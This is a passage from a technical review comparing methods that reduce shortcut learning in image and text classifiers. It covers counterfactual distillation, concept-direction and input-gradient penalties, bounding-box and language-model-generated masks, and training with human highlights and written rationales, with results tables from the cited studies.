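A region penalty can easily target the grey squares in the planted-shortcut tests. In photographs and medical scans, a shortcut can be as diffuse as a colour cast or as complex as a person's gender, and the training set may contain only a few exceptions to it. Delzer and Bender set up these harder conditions to compare five correction methods, applying each to the same biased networks with the same small datasets.

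### Small datasets with few exceptions

Each dataset has two classes and one known shortcut.

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (artificial) | Tell a dark red square from a bright one | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Tell whether a celebrity is smiling | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Tell whether a celebrity has blond hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Find breast cancer metastases in microscope images of tissue | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
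| Follicles | Tell resting from growing ovarian follicles by their layers of cells | Size of the follicle |

Delzer and Bender made two versions of every dataset except Follicles, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of each class. The exceptions form a small group in each class, with eight training images and two validation images. In the asymmetric version, one class contains both shortcut values equally often, so only the other class has a small group. The 1,507 follicle images kept their natural proportions, and the smallest group makes up about 8% of them.

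The starting point for each dataset was a single ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, trained on labels alone. On symmetric Squares, it scored 97.5% on the validation images but 51.1% on a test set with four groups of equal size, hardly better than guessing. The study's main measure is *average group accuracy*, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups.

Four of the methods need group labels. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, gives more weight in training to the groups with the highest loss. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, on a set with equal numbers of examples from each group. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use the labels to find the direction in the network's activations that represents the shortcut. P-ClArC then suppresses that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the network's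 sensitivity to it.

### Counterfactual distillation

The remaining method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels. It uses *counterfactuals*, which are slightly altered versions of an image that change the model's prediction. Suppose the model labels a face with a faint watermark "not smiling". CFKD alters the photograph step by step until the model labels it "smiling". It makes the changes with an image generator trained on the same biased photographs, so that the result looks like a photograph rather than the original with invisible noise added. If the corners of the mouth turned up, the model was responding to the core feature, but if only the watermark became bolder, it was responding to the shortcut.

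A teacher, ideally a human expert, then labels the altered face. If the person still isn't smiling, the image is a *false* counterfactual, and the method adds it to the training set with the label "not smiling". The original training set lacked unsmiling faces with bold watermarks. If the teacher agrees that the person is now smiling, the method discards the image, because it would usually add to a group that is already large. The method then trains the network's last layer on the enlarged set.

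Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for each training and validation image. Their procedure stops later counterfactuals from changing the same feature as earlier ones, so a set of four can reveal more than one shortcut.

Like Schramowski and colleagues' counterexamples, the teacher's answers indicate that a particular change should not affect the label. But the teacher doesn't have to mark a region or edit the image, so the method can address a colour cast. In earlier work that Delzer and Bender cite, CFKD also reduced bias when the training data had no images from the exceptional groups, as when every cuckoo is photographed on a forest path. Group DRO and DFR cannot be used in that case because they need images from every group.

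### Accuracy with correct group labels

Each cell gives average group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. The last row is the mean over the nine datasets.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
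| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
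| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

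CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. It was the only method that helped much on CelebA Blond, where the shortcut is the most complicated. Its lead over RR-ClArC is about five points in average group accuracy but only three in worst-group accuracy.

On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy by about six points, while the simpler group-label methods did well. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause. The altered tissue looked plausible to them, but a pathologist would need to judge whether it was realistic and correctly labeled.

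The study favours CFKD in several ways. Bender is one of the method's inventors. The teacher was a network trained on a version of the data with equal groups, so CFKD indirectly received information that the other methods lacked about the exceptional groups. A human expert might provide the same information, but could make mistakes on strange-looking images.

DFR, by contrast, was at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining the last layer on images held out from the original training, but Delzer and Bender reused training images to keep the comparison equal. There were usually 32 of these, and the network already classified them all correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the layer barely changed. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the network still got some of them wrong, DFR gained 10 points. The ranking may therefore be quite different when there are hundreds of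 exceptions.

### When the group labels are inferred

Delzer and Bender also ran the four group-label methods with labels inferred by spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy computes a heatmap for every image and arranges the heatmaps by similarity, so that images where the model relies on the same cue should form a cluster. A person then decides which clusters reflect the shortcut.

This produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. For CelebA Blond, the images often clustered by background colour instead of gender. In symmetric Camelyon17, a few images had a black bar across them, and these stood out more than the images with an unusual colour cast. Even where SpRAy worked, the labels for small groups could be poor. In symmetric CelebA Smiling, it assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the bold-watermark group, but only 20% belonged there.

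The table shows average group accuracy with correct labels, then with inferred ones.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
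| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

Each method lost between one and four points on average across these datasets. RR-ClArC varied most, and on Follicles it scored below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

The problem is probably worse than these figures show. They leave out the four datasets on which SpRAy failed. Delzer and Bender also knew what shortcut they were looking for. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they drew the clusters by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone without prior knowledge of the shortcut could reproduce the result.

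### Two validation images per group

Some of the changes in the table can't be due to label quality. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC scored seven points higher with the inferred labels than with the correct ones, even though the two sets were almost identical. The more likely cause is how Delzer and Bender had to choose between trained models.

A group with two validation images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. Classifying one more image correctly raises the average over four groups by 12.5 points, more than most differences between the methods. A model that correctly classifies only 30% of an exceptional group still has a 9% chance of getting both validation images right, so a search that produced 100 such models would be expected to find about nine that scored perfectly on that group by luck.

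Delzer and Bender found several cases where this selection went wrong. For P-ClArC on asymmetric CelebA Blond, validation accuracy was highest when they suppressed the shortcut at the first layer, but test accuracy was highest at the sixth. With inferred labels on symmetric CelebA Smiling, the RR-ClArC model with the best validation score reached 57.0% on the test set, while the model ranked twelfth on validation would have done about as well as the one chosen with correct labels. On Follicles with inferred labels, choosing by validation score was hardly better than choosing at random.

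The problem is worst for methods with many settings. RR-ClArC requires choosing a layer, a type of direction, a form of the penalty and a weight, and the search for the weight ran from 0.1 to 10 million. Group DRO had one setting to tune and gave steadier results. CFKD ran mostly on default settings and used the teacher's answers to decide when to stop, so it did not depend on the rare validation images in the same way.

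Most of the planted-shortcut experiments avoided this difficulty by tuning on shifted data. Their results show what a method can achieve with good settings, but a developer with two exceptions per group may be unable to find those settings.

### A concept direction against a pixel mask

Dreyer and colleagues compared RR-ClArC with RRR, the penalty on input gradients. They planted three shortcuts, each in a single class: extra brightness in X-rays of hands, a hidden message in the pixel values of skin images, and a timestamp on ImageNet photographs. They then added the artefact to every test image. They also used a natural shortcut in CelebA, where people with visible collars are less often blond, and tested on photographs with collars.

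The table gives accuracy on test images with the artefact, averaged here over three network designs.

| Training | Bone age (brightness) | Skin lesions (hidden message) | ImageNet (timestamp) | CelebA (collar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 46.8% | 51.5% | 49.9% | 66.5% |
| RRR | 49.1% | 57.5% | 55.9% | 80.5% |
| P-ClArC | 61.1% | 46.2% | 59.6% | 60.1% |
| A-ClArC | 60.2% | 62.4% | 64.7% | 71.3% |
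| RR-ClArC | 74.1% | 67.9% | 65.8% | 81.8% |

RRR helped little with brightness, as expected. That shortcut has no location, so the mask covered the whole image, and the penalty discouraged the network from using the hand as well. On the collars, which have a location, RRR scored within about a point of RR-ClArC. The timestamp result is more surprising, because RRR had exact masks and still scored ten points lower than a method that needs only a yes-or-no label per image. The ten passes of fine-tuning may have been too few for RRR, or its penalty may have missed the network's response to a complete timestamp, since an input gradient measures only the response to small changes.

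RR-ClArC lowered average accuracy on images without the artefact by 0.1 to 3.6 points. P-ClArC could lower it far more, and on skin lesions it reduced one network's accuracy on such images from 84.2% to 19.7%. Dreyer and colleagues also confirmed that it helps to correct one class at a time. Removing the timestamp's direction for all classes made networks worse at recognising objects such as digital clocks, whereas penalising it only for the class with the planted timestamps did not.

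The quality of the direction also mattered. Dreyer and colleagues added each planted artefact to images and measured how the activations moved. Directions from the correlation formula had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the average movement, compared with less than 0.6 for directions from the usual classifiers.

RR-ClArC works on a concept, but it is not concept supervision. Neither Dreyer and colleagues nor Delzer and Bender included a concept bottleneck, and the TravelingBirds experiments included no region penalty. Yan and colleagues combined concepts with masks in EA-CBM but did not test it under shift. None of these studies compares a concept bottleneck with an input-gradient penalty on the same shifted data, so they do not show which reduces shortcut reliance more.

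### Bounding boxes

A bounding box, a rectangle around an object, is quicker to draw than an outline but always includes some background. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, designed a loss to allow for this. If $A^+_p$ is the positive attribution at pixel $p$, their *energy loss* is

$$L_{\text{exp}} = -\,\frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{box}} A^+_p}{\sum_{p} A^+_p}.$$

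This loss rewards the model for placing a larger share of its attribution inside the box, but lets the model ignore background in the box's corners. The L1 loss tested as an alternative encourages even attribution across the entire box.

The energy loss worked well with few boxes and with inaccurate ones. On a standard set of photographs of everyday objects, boxes on 25 training images, 1% of the total, raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 points. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% hardly affected the results with the energy loss but clearly worsened them with the L1 loss. However, these are measures of plausibility, and the energy loss directly optimises the first, the share of attribution inside the boxes.

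To test performance under distribution shift, Rao and colleagues used a version of Waterbirds whose training images show every landbird on land and every waterbird on water. They drew bounding boxes on 1% of the training images and trained two sets of models, one to recognise the bird and one to recognise the background. For the background task, they rewarded attribution outside the box.

| Training | Birds: worst group | Birds: overall | Background: worst group | Background: overall |
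|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 43.4% | 68.7% | 56.6% | 80.1% |
| L1 loss | 51.1% | 69.5% | 58.8% | 82.2% |
| Energy loss | 56.1% | 71.2% | 62.8% | 83.6% |

Together, the two tasks are a good control for the content of the annotations. Bird and background always agree in training, so the labels for both tasks are identical. In the worst group, waterbirds on land, a network that predicts "water" is right about the bird and wrong about the background, which is why the two baseline figures add up to 100%. A general smoothing effect might push the network towards the bird or the background, but not both. The energy loss improved both tasks, so the location of the boxes must have mattered.

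The correction was still far from complete, since 56.1% is not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing. The table also covers only B-cos networks, whose attributions are exact sums of pixel contributions. The loss may work less well with attributions that describe the network less faithfully.

### Masks from a language model

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) replaces the human annotator with other models. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, lists visible properties for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. An image-segmentation model, GroundedSAM, outlines each property where it detects it in the training photographs. The procedure drops properties that appear in too few images of the class, then merges the remaining outlines into one mask per photograph.

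The masks guide the fine-tuning of vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and use attention to combine them. If $\Phi_p$ is the attribution of patch $p$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $S$ is the set of patches in the mask, the explanation loss is

$$L_{\text{exp}} = -\frac{0.5}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log\Phi_p \;-\; \frac{1.2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\notin S}\log(1-\Phi_p),$$

where $\bar S$ contains the patches outside the mask. The first term is attribution alignment and the second is an attribution penalty. Training used only 1,500 photographs, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes.

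One of the tests, SI-Score, varies the position, rotation and size of objects in artificial scenes. The results below are for ViT-B, a standard transformer. RRDA uses explanations to guide changes to the training images, and RobustViT aligns attributions with the outline of the whole object.

| Training | Position varied | Rotation varied | Size varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 34.3% | 40.3% | 55.3% |
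| GradMask | 35.2% | 42.2% | 57.5% |
| RRR | 36.4% | 44.8% | 59.1% |
| RRDA | 38.5% | 50.7% | 62.7% |
| RobustViT | 39.0% | 51.7% | 62.5% |
| Concept-guided fine-tuning | 39.2% | 52.2% | 63.2% |

The concept masks clearly beat both gradient penalties, but their advantage over RRDA and RobustViT is at most 1.4 points. One passage in the paper swaps the descriptions of RRR and GradMask, so it is slightly uncertain which row belongs to which method. Elisha and colleagues adapted the older methods, which were designed for full training, to brief fine-tuning.

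On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that standard models misclassify, concept-guided fine-tuning raised ViT-B's accuracy from 16.1% to 26.1%. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, accuracy rose from 35.1% to 42.3%. The improvement was about as large for the 500 classes left out of the fine-tuning, so the networks had not merely memorised which features to use for particular classes.

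Most of this gain did not require concepts. When Elisha and colleagues substituted an outline of the whole object and kept everything else the same, accuracy was 24.1% on ImageNet-A and 41.7% on ObjectNet. Concept masks, which outline parts such as the beak and wings, therefore added two points on one test and less than one on the other. They had a clearer advantage on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with 82.6% accuracy compared with 80.3% for object outlines. Scores for the same method differ between the paper's tables, by as much as 12 points on ObjectNet, so only comparisons within a table are safe.

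The paper also tests the two halves of the loss separately. Accuracy on ImageNet-A stayed at 24.1% without the term that rewards attribution inside the mask, but fell to 19.1% without the penalty for attribution outside it. On artistic renditions of objects, which often have plain backgrounds, dropping the reward did more harm than dropping the penalty. This pattern makes sense if the penalty mainly removes reliance on backgrounds. These tests did not include random masks, so part of the improvement could still come from fine-tuning with any additional constraint.

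The supplement to *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* reports that RRR was notably sensitive to its settings and had to be tuned separately for each network, while the paper's own method used the same loss weights throughout. Friedrich and colleagues found RRR the least sensitive of the six methods they compared, but they trained small convolutional networks from scratch on images with planted squares. RRR's stability in those tests may not carry over to fine-tuning large pretrained networks.

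### X-rays and skin lesions

Expert masks are harder to replace in medicine, where, according to the supplement, a general language model may propose imprecise or incomplete concepts. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) asked experts for a short description of each class instead of masks. Their method divides the classifier's heatmap into clusters and gives them, with the image and the description, to GPT-4o, a model that accepts both pictures and text. GPT-4o assesses whether each cluster covers a relevant part of the image, and the clusters it judges irrelevant become the mask for ordinary RRR training.

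They tested this on skin lesions and knee X-rays. Half of the benign skin images used for training contained coloured bandages, but only ten of the 1,800 malignant ones did. In the test set, bandages were equally common in both classes, so relying on them could lower the score. Relying on patches could not lower the score in Friedrich and colleagues' test, which had none. For the knees, the shortcut was a letter at the edge of the X-ray, added to 50% of healthy training images and 2.5% of arthritic ones.

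The method significantly raised worst-group accuracy on both datasets without lowering average group accuracy, and Koebler and colleagues report that none of the group-balancing methods did the same. DFR did not help on either dataset. Discarding images until all groups were equal in size raised worst-group accuracy the most on the knee images but lowered overall accuracy.

Replacing the model that judged the clusters shows how much mask quality mattered. Marking a cluster as irrelevant counted as correct if the cluster contained part of the letter.

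| Model judging the clusters | Correct judgements | Gain in worst-group accuracy on knees |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

Better masks gave larger gains, as expected if the model learns from their content. But the gains for the two larger models varied by 6 to 9 points between runs, so the difference between them could be chance. Poor masks still gave nearly half of the best result, perhaps because they often covered areas outside the joint, where a penalty does little harm.

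A few expert labels can also help without any masks. Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, studied collapsed lungs in CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays in which the shortcut is a medical device such as a tube. An expert labels a few images by whether they show a device. A pretrained network converts every X-ray into a list of numbers, and each remaining image receives the label whose examples it resembles most on average. Unlike SpRAy, this procedure starts from examples of the shortcut, so it is less likely to find a different shortcut.

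A simple classifier on those numbers had a worst-group accuracy of 35.6%. Giving more weight to the rare groups, as identified by the inferred labels, raised this to 71.0%. The full method, which also trains the representation to be similar for images of the same patient with and without a device, reached 73.0%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from knowing which images belonged to the rare groups. DFR scored 58.6%, but Nadir and colleagues ran it on a different network without medical pretraining, so the gap is weak evidence of how the methods compare.

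Expert boxes have also improved chest X-ray models when the test images came from the same collection as the training images. Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, trained a transformer's attention to match boxes around signs of disease, and added a term that makes the attention maps for different diseases less alike. The combination did better than two existing methods, and the added term, which needs no boxes, had a strong effect. However, a shortcut shared by the training and test images could have gone unnoticed.

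None of these medical tests includes a hospital that was absent from training. In Camelyon17, for example, both hospitals appear in training and only their proportions change at test time. A network could pass by learning to ignore the difference between the two hospitals' colour casts and still fail on images from a third, as the pneumonia classifier did on scans from new hospitals.

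## Human rationales in text and written reasoning

Highlighted words in a text work like a mask of relevant pixels in an image, and they can be used in training the same way. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attribution method scores each token, and the loss can compare those scores with the highlights. Written reasons need different treatment because they use words and background knowledge that are not in the input. A language model can learn to write such reasons itself, and many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can supervise that text too.

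### Aligning attributions with highlights

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, compared 18 versions of attribution alignment for text. Let $a_t$ be 1 if the annotator highlighted token $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $r_t$, between 0 and 1, be the model's attribution for that token when it considers the correct label. For a text of $n$ tokens, the version based on absolute error is

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |r_t - a_t|.$$

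This loss pushes every highlighted token towards 1 and every other token towards 0. The *order loss* asks for less. It requires only that each highlighted token outscore the highest-scoring token without a highlight:

$$L_{\text{order}} = \sum_{t:\,a_t=1}\left(\min\left(\frac{r_t}{\max_{j:\,a_j=0} r_j}-1,\;0\right)\right)^2$$

If the middle two words of "an extraordinarily horrendous film" are highlighted and the model scores the four words 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, the mean absolute error is 0.325. Training on that error would keep adjusting the scores, whereas the order loss is already zero.

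Joshi and colleagues combined six losses of this kind with three sources of attribution scores: the input gradient multiplied by the input, the attention weights in the model's last layer, and an additional network that learns to produce the scores. They trained a medium-sized language model on short film reviews (SST) and tested it on longer film reviews (Movies) and on reviews of products and restaurants. They trained another on e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence may imply the second, contradict it or do neither, and tested it on MNLI, a different collection of such pairs.

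The table gives accuracy for the reviews and F1 for the sentence pairs, with the standard deviation over three runs. F1 for a class combines the share of that class's examples that the model identifies with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. The F1 scores here are averaged over the classes.

| Training | SST (familiar) | Movies (unseen) | e-SNLI (familiar) | MNLI (unseen) |
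|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 ± 0.8 | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 76.2 ± 1.3 | 46.2 ± 4.4 |
| Gradients, absolute error | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 78.8 ± 1.0 | 52.4 ± 4.5 |
| Gradients, order loss | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 84.5 ± 10.2 | 79.1 ± 0.9 | 55.3 ± 3.6 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 ± 0.9 | 96.2 ± 2.0 | 76.9 ± 0.9 | 50.3 ± 3.1 |
| Learned scores, cross-entropy | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 74.7 ± 14.5 | 69.1 ± 1.6 | 40.9 ± 1.2 |

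Highlights hardly changed accuracy on familiar reviews, where all 18 versions scored between 93.8% and 94.9%. On familiar sentence pairs, F1 rose by up to three points, but Joshi and colleagues found no significant improvement. Highlights changed scores on unseen data much more, raising some and lowering others.

One bad run of the model trained on labels alone could explain much of the six-point gain on long film reviews, because that model's results varied so much between runs. The gain on MNLI has better support, because all 12 versions based on gradients or attention scored above the baseline. However, the 55.3 is the best of 18 results, so a developer should expect a lower score.

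Some versions did harm. The order loss gave the best result on MNLI, but with gradients it had the lowest accuracy of the six losses on every unseen set of reviews. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the order loss is too lax for reviews, since a highlighted word needs to score only slightly higher than the rest, and that the other losses are too strict. This explanation is incomplete, because absolute error, which they count among the strict losses, did best on reviews. The learned scores often did worse than no highlights, perhaps because Joshi and colleagues trained the network that produces them to match the highlights but not to reflect what the model used.

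On SST, the order loss scored slightly higher than absolute error, but it scored 11 points lower on long reviews. A developer with only familiar data could not have told these versions apart.

An unseen dataset is also not quite a shifted test, because MNLI differs from e-SNLI in many ways and a model could improve on it without relying less on any particular shortcut. *Contrast sets* come closer. Their makers change a few words of an existing example, such as "big dog" to "small dog", to change its meaning but keep most surface cues the same. *Consistency* is the share of examples for which the model gets the original and every edited version right.

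On film reviews, the best version raised consistency from 73.9% to 81.8%. On the sentence pairs in MNLI, most of the gradient-based versions raised accuracy on the edited examples from 43.7% to about 52%, but their consistency stayed between 14.9% and 17.5%, compared with 16.8% for labels alone. The best attention-based version reached a consistency of 19.3%. The rise in accuracy on MNLI is weak evidence that the models had stopped using shortcuts, because they did not become much better at telling the edited examples from the originals.

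### A word list in place of highlights

For sentiment, much of what annotators highlight is predictable. Joshi and colleagues replaced the individual highlights with two existing lists of emotionally loaded words, marking listed words as important wherever they appeared. With gradient-based importance scores and an absolute-error penalty, accuracy on long film reviews was 95.8% with the lists and 95.5% with highlights, and accuracy on product reviews was 92.0% with either. Consistency on contrast sets was 83.5% with the lists and 81.5% with highlights.

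Models trained with word lists did worse on short artificial sentences that test specific skills, such as handling negation. Only one version trained with word lists had a lower average failure rate than the model trained on labels alone, while several versions trained with individual highlights did. This may be because a list marks "horrendous" the same way even when "not" comes before it. A list would also be hard to write for sentence pairs. In the earlier race dog example, "track" matters only because the other sentence mentions a yard.

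Highlights on only part of the training set gave erratic results. When Joshi and colleagues randomly chose which reviews had highlights, accuracy on long film reviews was 92.4% with highlights on 5% of the training set, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with 50% and 95.5% with all of it. More annotation should not make a model worse, so variation between runs probably explains some of this pattern.

Results also depended on which reviews had highlights. Highlighting the 5% of reviews where the original model's strongest attributions were weakest gave 96.5%. Highlighting the half of the training set where the model was least confident in the right label gave 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. On the artificial sentences, only the model trained on fully annotated data did better than the one trained on labels alone.

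### When the highlighted words are not enough

Attribution alignment treats every highlight as correct and every highlighted word as equally useful. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) tested whether human highlights contain the information a model needs. They trained the language model BERT on full texts and then gave it only the highlighted parts.

The effect of keeping only the highlighted text depended on the dataset. On MultiRC, which asks whether an answer to a question about a passage is right, accuracy rose from 68% with the full passage to 74% with the highlighted sentences alone, which left out distracting material. On FEVER, which asks whether a Wikipedia passage supports a claim, accuracy hardly changed, and on e-SNLI it fell from 89.7% to 73.9%. Part of that fall may be because text with most of its words missing is unlike ordinary text.

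A reasonable highlight can be incomplete, as one FEVER example shows. The claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. Pictures. The passage describes an agreement between the two companies to co-produce films, and later states that Legendary has belonged to the Wanda Group since 2016. The annotator did not highlight the sentence about Wanda, which is the clearest evidence against the claim.

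Even on MultiRC, where highlights helped overall, 26% of them led the model to a wrong answer. The model would have answered about a quarter of those questions correctly from the full passage.

Carton and colleagues found that removing words from human highlights did more damage than adding irrelevant ones. On MultiRC, the highlights kept their advantage over the full passage until about 40% of their words were deleted at random. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On the other two datasets, highlights seemed to need more than 90% of their words to be useful. A loss that penalizes missing and extra words equally is therefore a poor fit.

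Carton and colleagues used these findings to improve a *rationale model*, in which one network selects words and another predicts the label from the selection. The structure resembles a concept bottleneck, with words in place of concepts. If $\hat a_t$ is the predicted probability that token $t$ belongs to the rationale and $\ell$ is cross-entropy, one of their changes gives extra weight to the highlighted words:

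$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda a_t\big)\,\ell(a_t,\hat a_t)$$

They also tried selecting whole sentences, ignoring highlights that led to wrong predictions, and tagging words as important or unimportant instead of hiding the unimportant ones.

| Model | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | 68.1% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| Rationale model, standard training on highlights | 67.0% | 90.7% | 87.8% |
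| Best modified version | 71.2% | 91.5% | 90.1% |

The gain on e-SNLI was not significant, and ignoring unhelpful highlights either made no difference or made results worse. The best version on every dataset used tags, which direct the predictor to useful words. The predictor still received the whole text, so it could use a shortcut elsewhere in it. Carton and colleagues tested only on data like the training data, where reliance on a shortcut would not show.

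Their ordinary BERT reached 89.7% accuracy on e-SNLI, while the labels-only model in *ER-TEST* had an F1 of 76.2. The measures and models differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Joshi and colleagues started from a weak model, which would have left more room for highlights to improve results on MNLI.

Highlights can themselves contain a shortcut. When Carton and colleagues also trained BERT on highlighted text, its accuracy on the highlighted parts of e-SNLI approached 100%. The annotators followed different instructions for each label, so the pattern of highlighting probably revealed the answer.

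*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) trains the selecting and predicting networks together. Its loss rewards a selection that matches the highlights, supports the right label by itself, and leaves the model less confident when removed. The paper reports better explanations and better accuracy on familiar and unseen data. Its main gains, 11% on e-SNLI and 3% on a set of common-sense questions, are in a composite score of accuracy, fidelity and plausibility, so they do not measure reliance on shortcuts.

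### Learning to write a reason

Written reasons can enter training in several ways. Hartmann and Sonntag describe a method in which a program translates a written reason into a rule, such as "if the text contains this phrase, give it this label". The rules then label new texts, and the model trains on the enlarged set. Another method, similar to a bottleneck, trains one model to write an explanation and a second to predict the label from that explanation alone.

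The third method, *self-rationalisation*, trains a single model to produce both the label and the explanation. For an input $x$ with label $y$ and a human rationale of $m$ tokens $e_1,\dots,e_m$, a model that writes the label first has the loss

$$L = -\log p(y\mid x)\;-\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p\big(e_j\mid x,\,y,\,e_1,\dots,e_{j-1}\big).$$

The first term is the usual loss on the label. The second trains the model to assign high probability to each token of the human rationale, given everything before it. The model produces the label before the explanation, so the explanation cannot affect the label when the model is in use. The rationale can help only during training, by changing the parameters that both outputs share. A multitask concept model has the same limitation.

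Few studies directly compare highlights with free-text rationales. Hartmann and Sonntag found one, on e-SNLI, in which the two gave similar results. They point out that annotators of that dataset were encouraged to include the highlighted words in their sentences, so both may have contained much the same information.

### Robustness with few and many examples

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained six language models with and without human-written explanations. The models came from the BART, T5 and GPT-2 families and had 140 to 774 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The training sets contained 1,000 to 100,000 sentence pairs or 1,000 to 7,598 common-sense questions.

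The sentence pairs contain many shortcuts. In the training data, "sleeping" and "nobody" tend to appear in pairs labelled "contradiction" and "outdoors" in pairs labelled "implication". Pairs whose two sentences share most of their words are also usually labelled "implication". Ross, Peters and Marasović built a hard subset of the test data from examples where these cues point to the wrong label. They also used pairs that people had edited to change the label, and HANS, a set of artificial sentences designed to detect models that rely on shared words.

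With 1,000 training pairs, explanations helped the BART and GPT-2 models. The larger BART model gained 1.1 points on ordinary test data, 1.8 on the edited pairs and 2.0 on the hard subset. Rationales shuffled between examples lowered all three scores. On HANS, the model stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing.

With more training data, the effect often reversed. All the BART and GPT-2 models except the larger BART did worse on the hard examples when they also learned to explain, and the gap between their easy and hard scores grew. T5 did not fit the pattern. Explanations lowered its score on HANS at every amount of data, but they narrowed the larger T5 model's gap between easy and hard examples when it had at least 5,000 training pairs.

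Within each model family, larger models generally gained more from explanations or lost less. The results for common-sense questions were similar but less regular, and most gains on the hard questions were no larger than the uncertainty in the averages. The common-sense dataset also contains far fewer shortcuts, with 43 suspicious words against 3,496 suspicious features in the sentence pairs, so explanations had less to correct.

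The theory of explanation constraints predicts that the constraints will help less as labels accumulate, but not that they will do harm. One possible reason for the reversal is that a small model with plenty of labels has less to learn from the explanations but still has to use some of its capacity to write them. Ross, Peters and Marasović did not test this.

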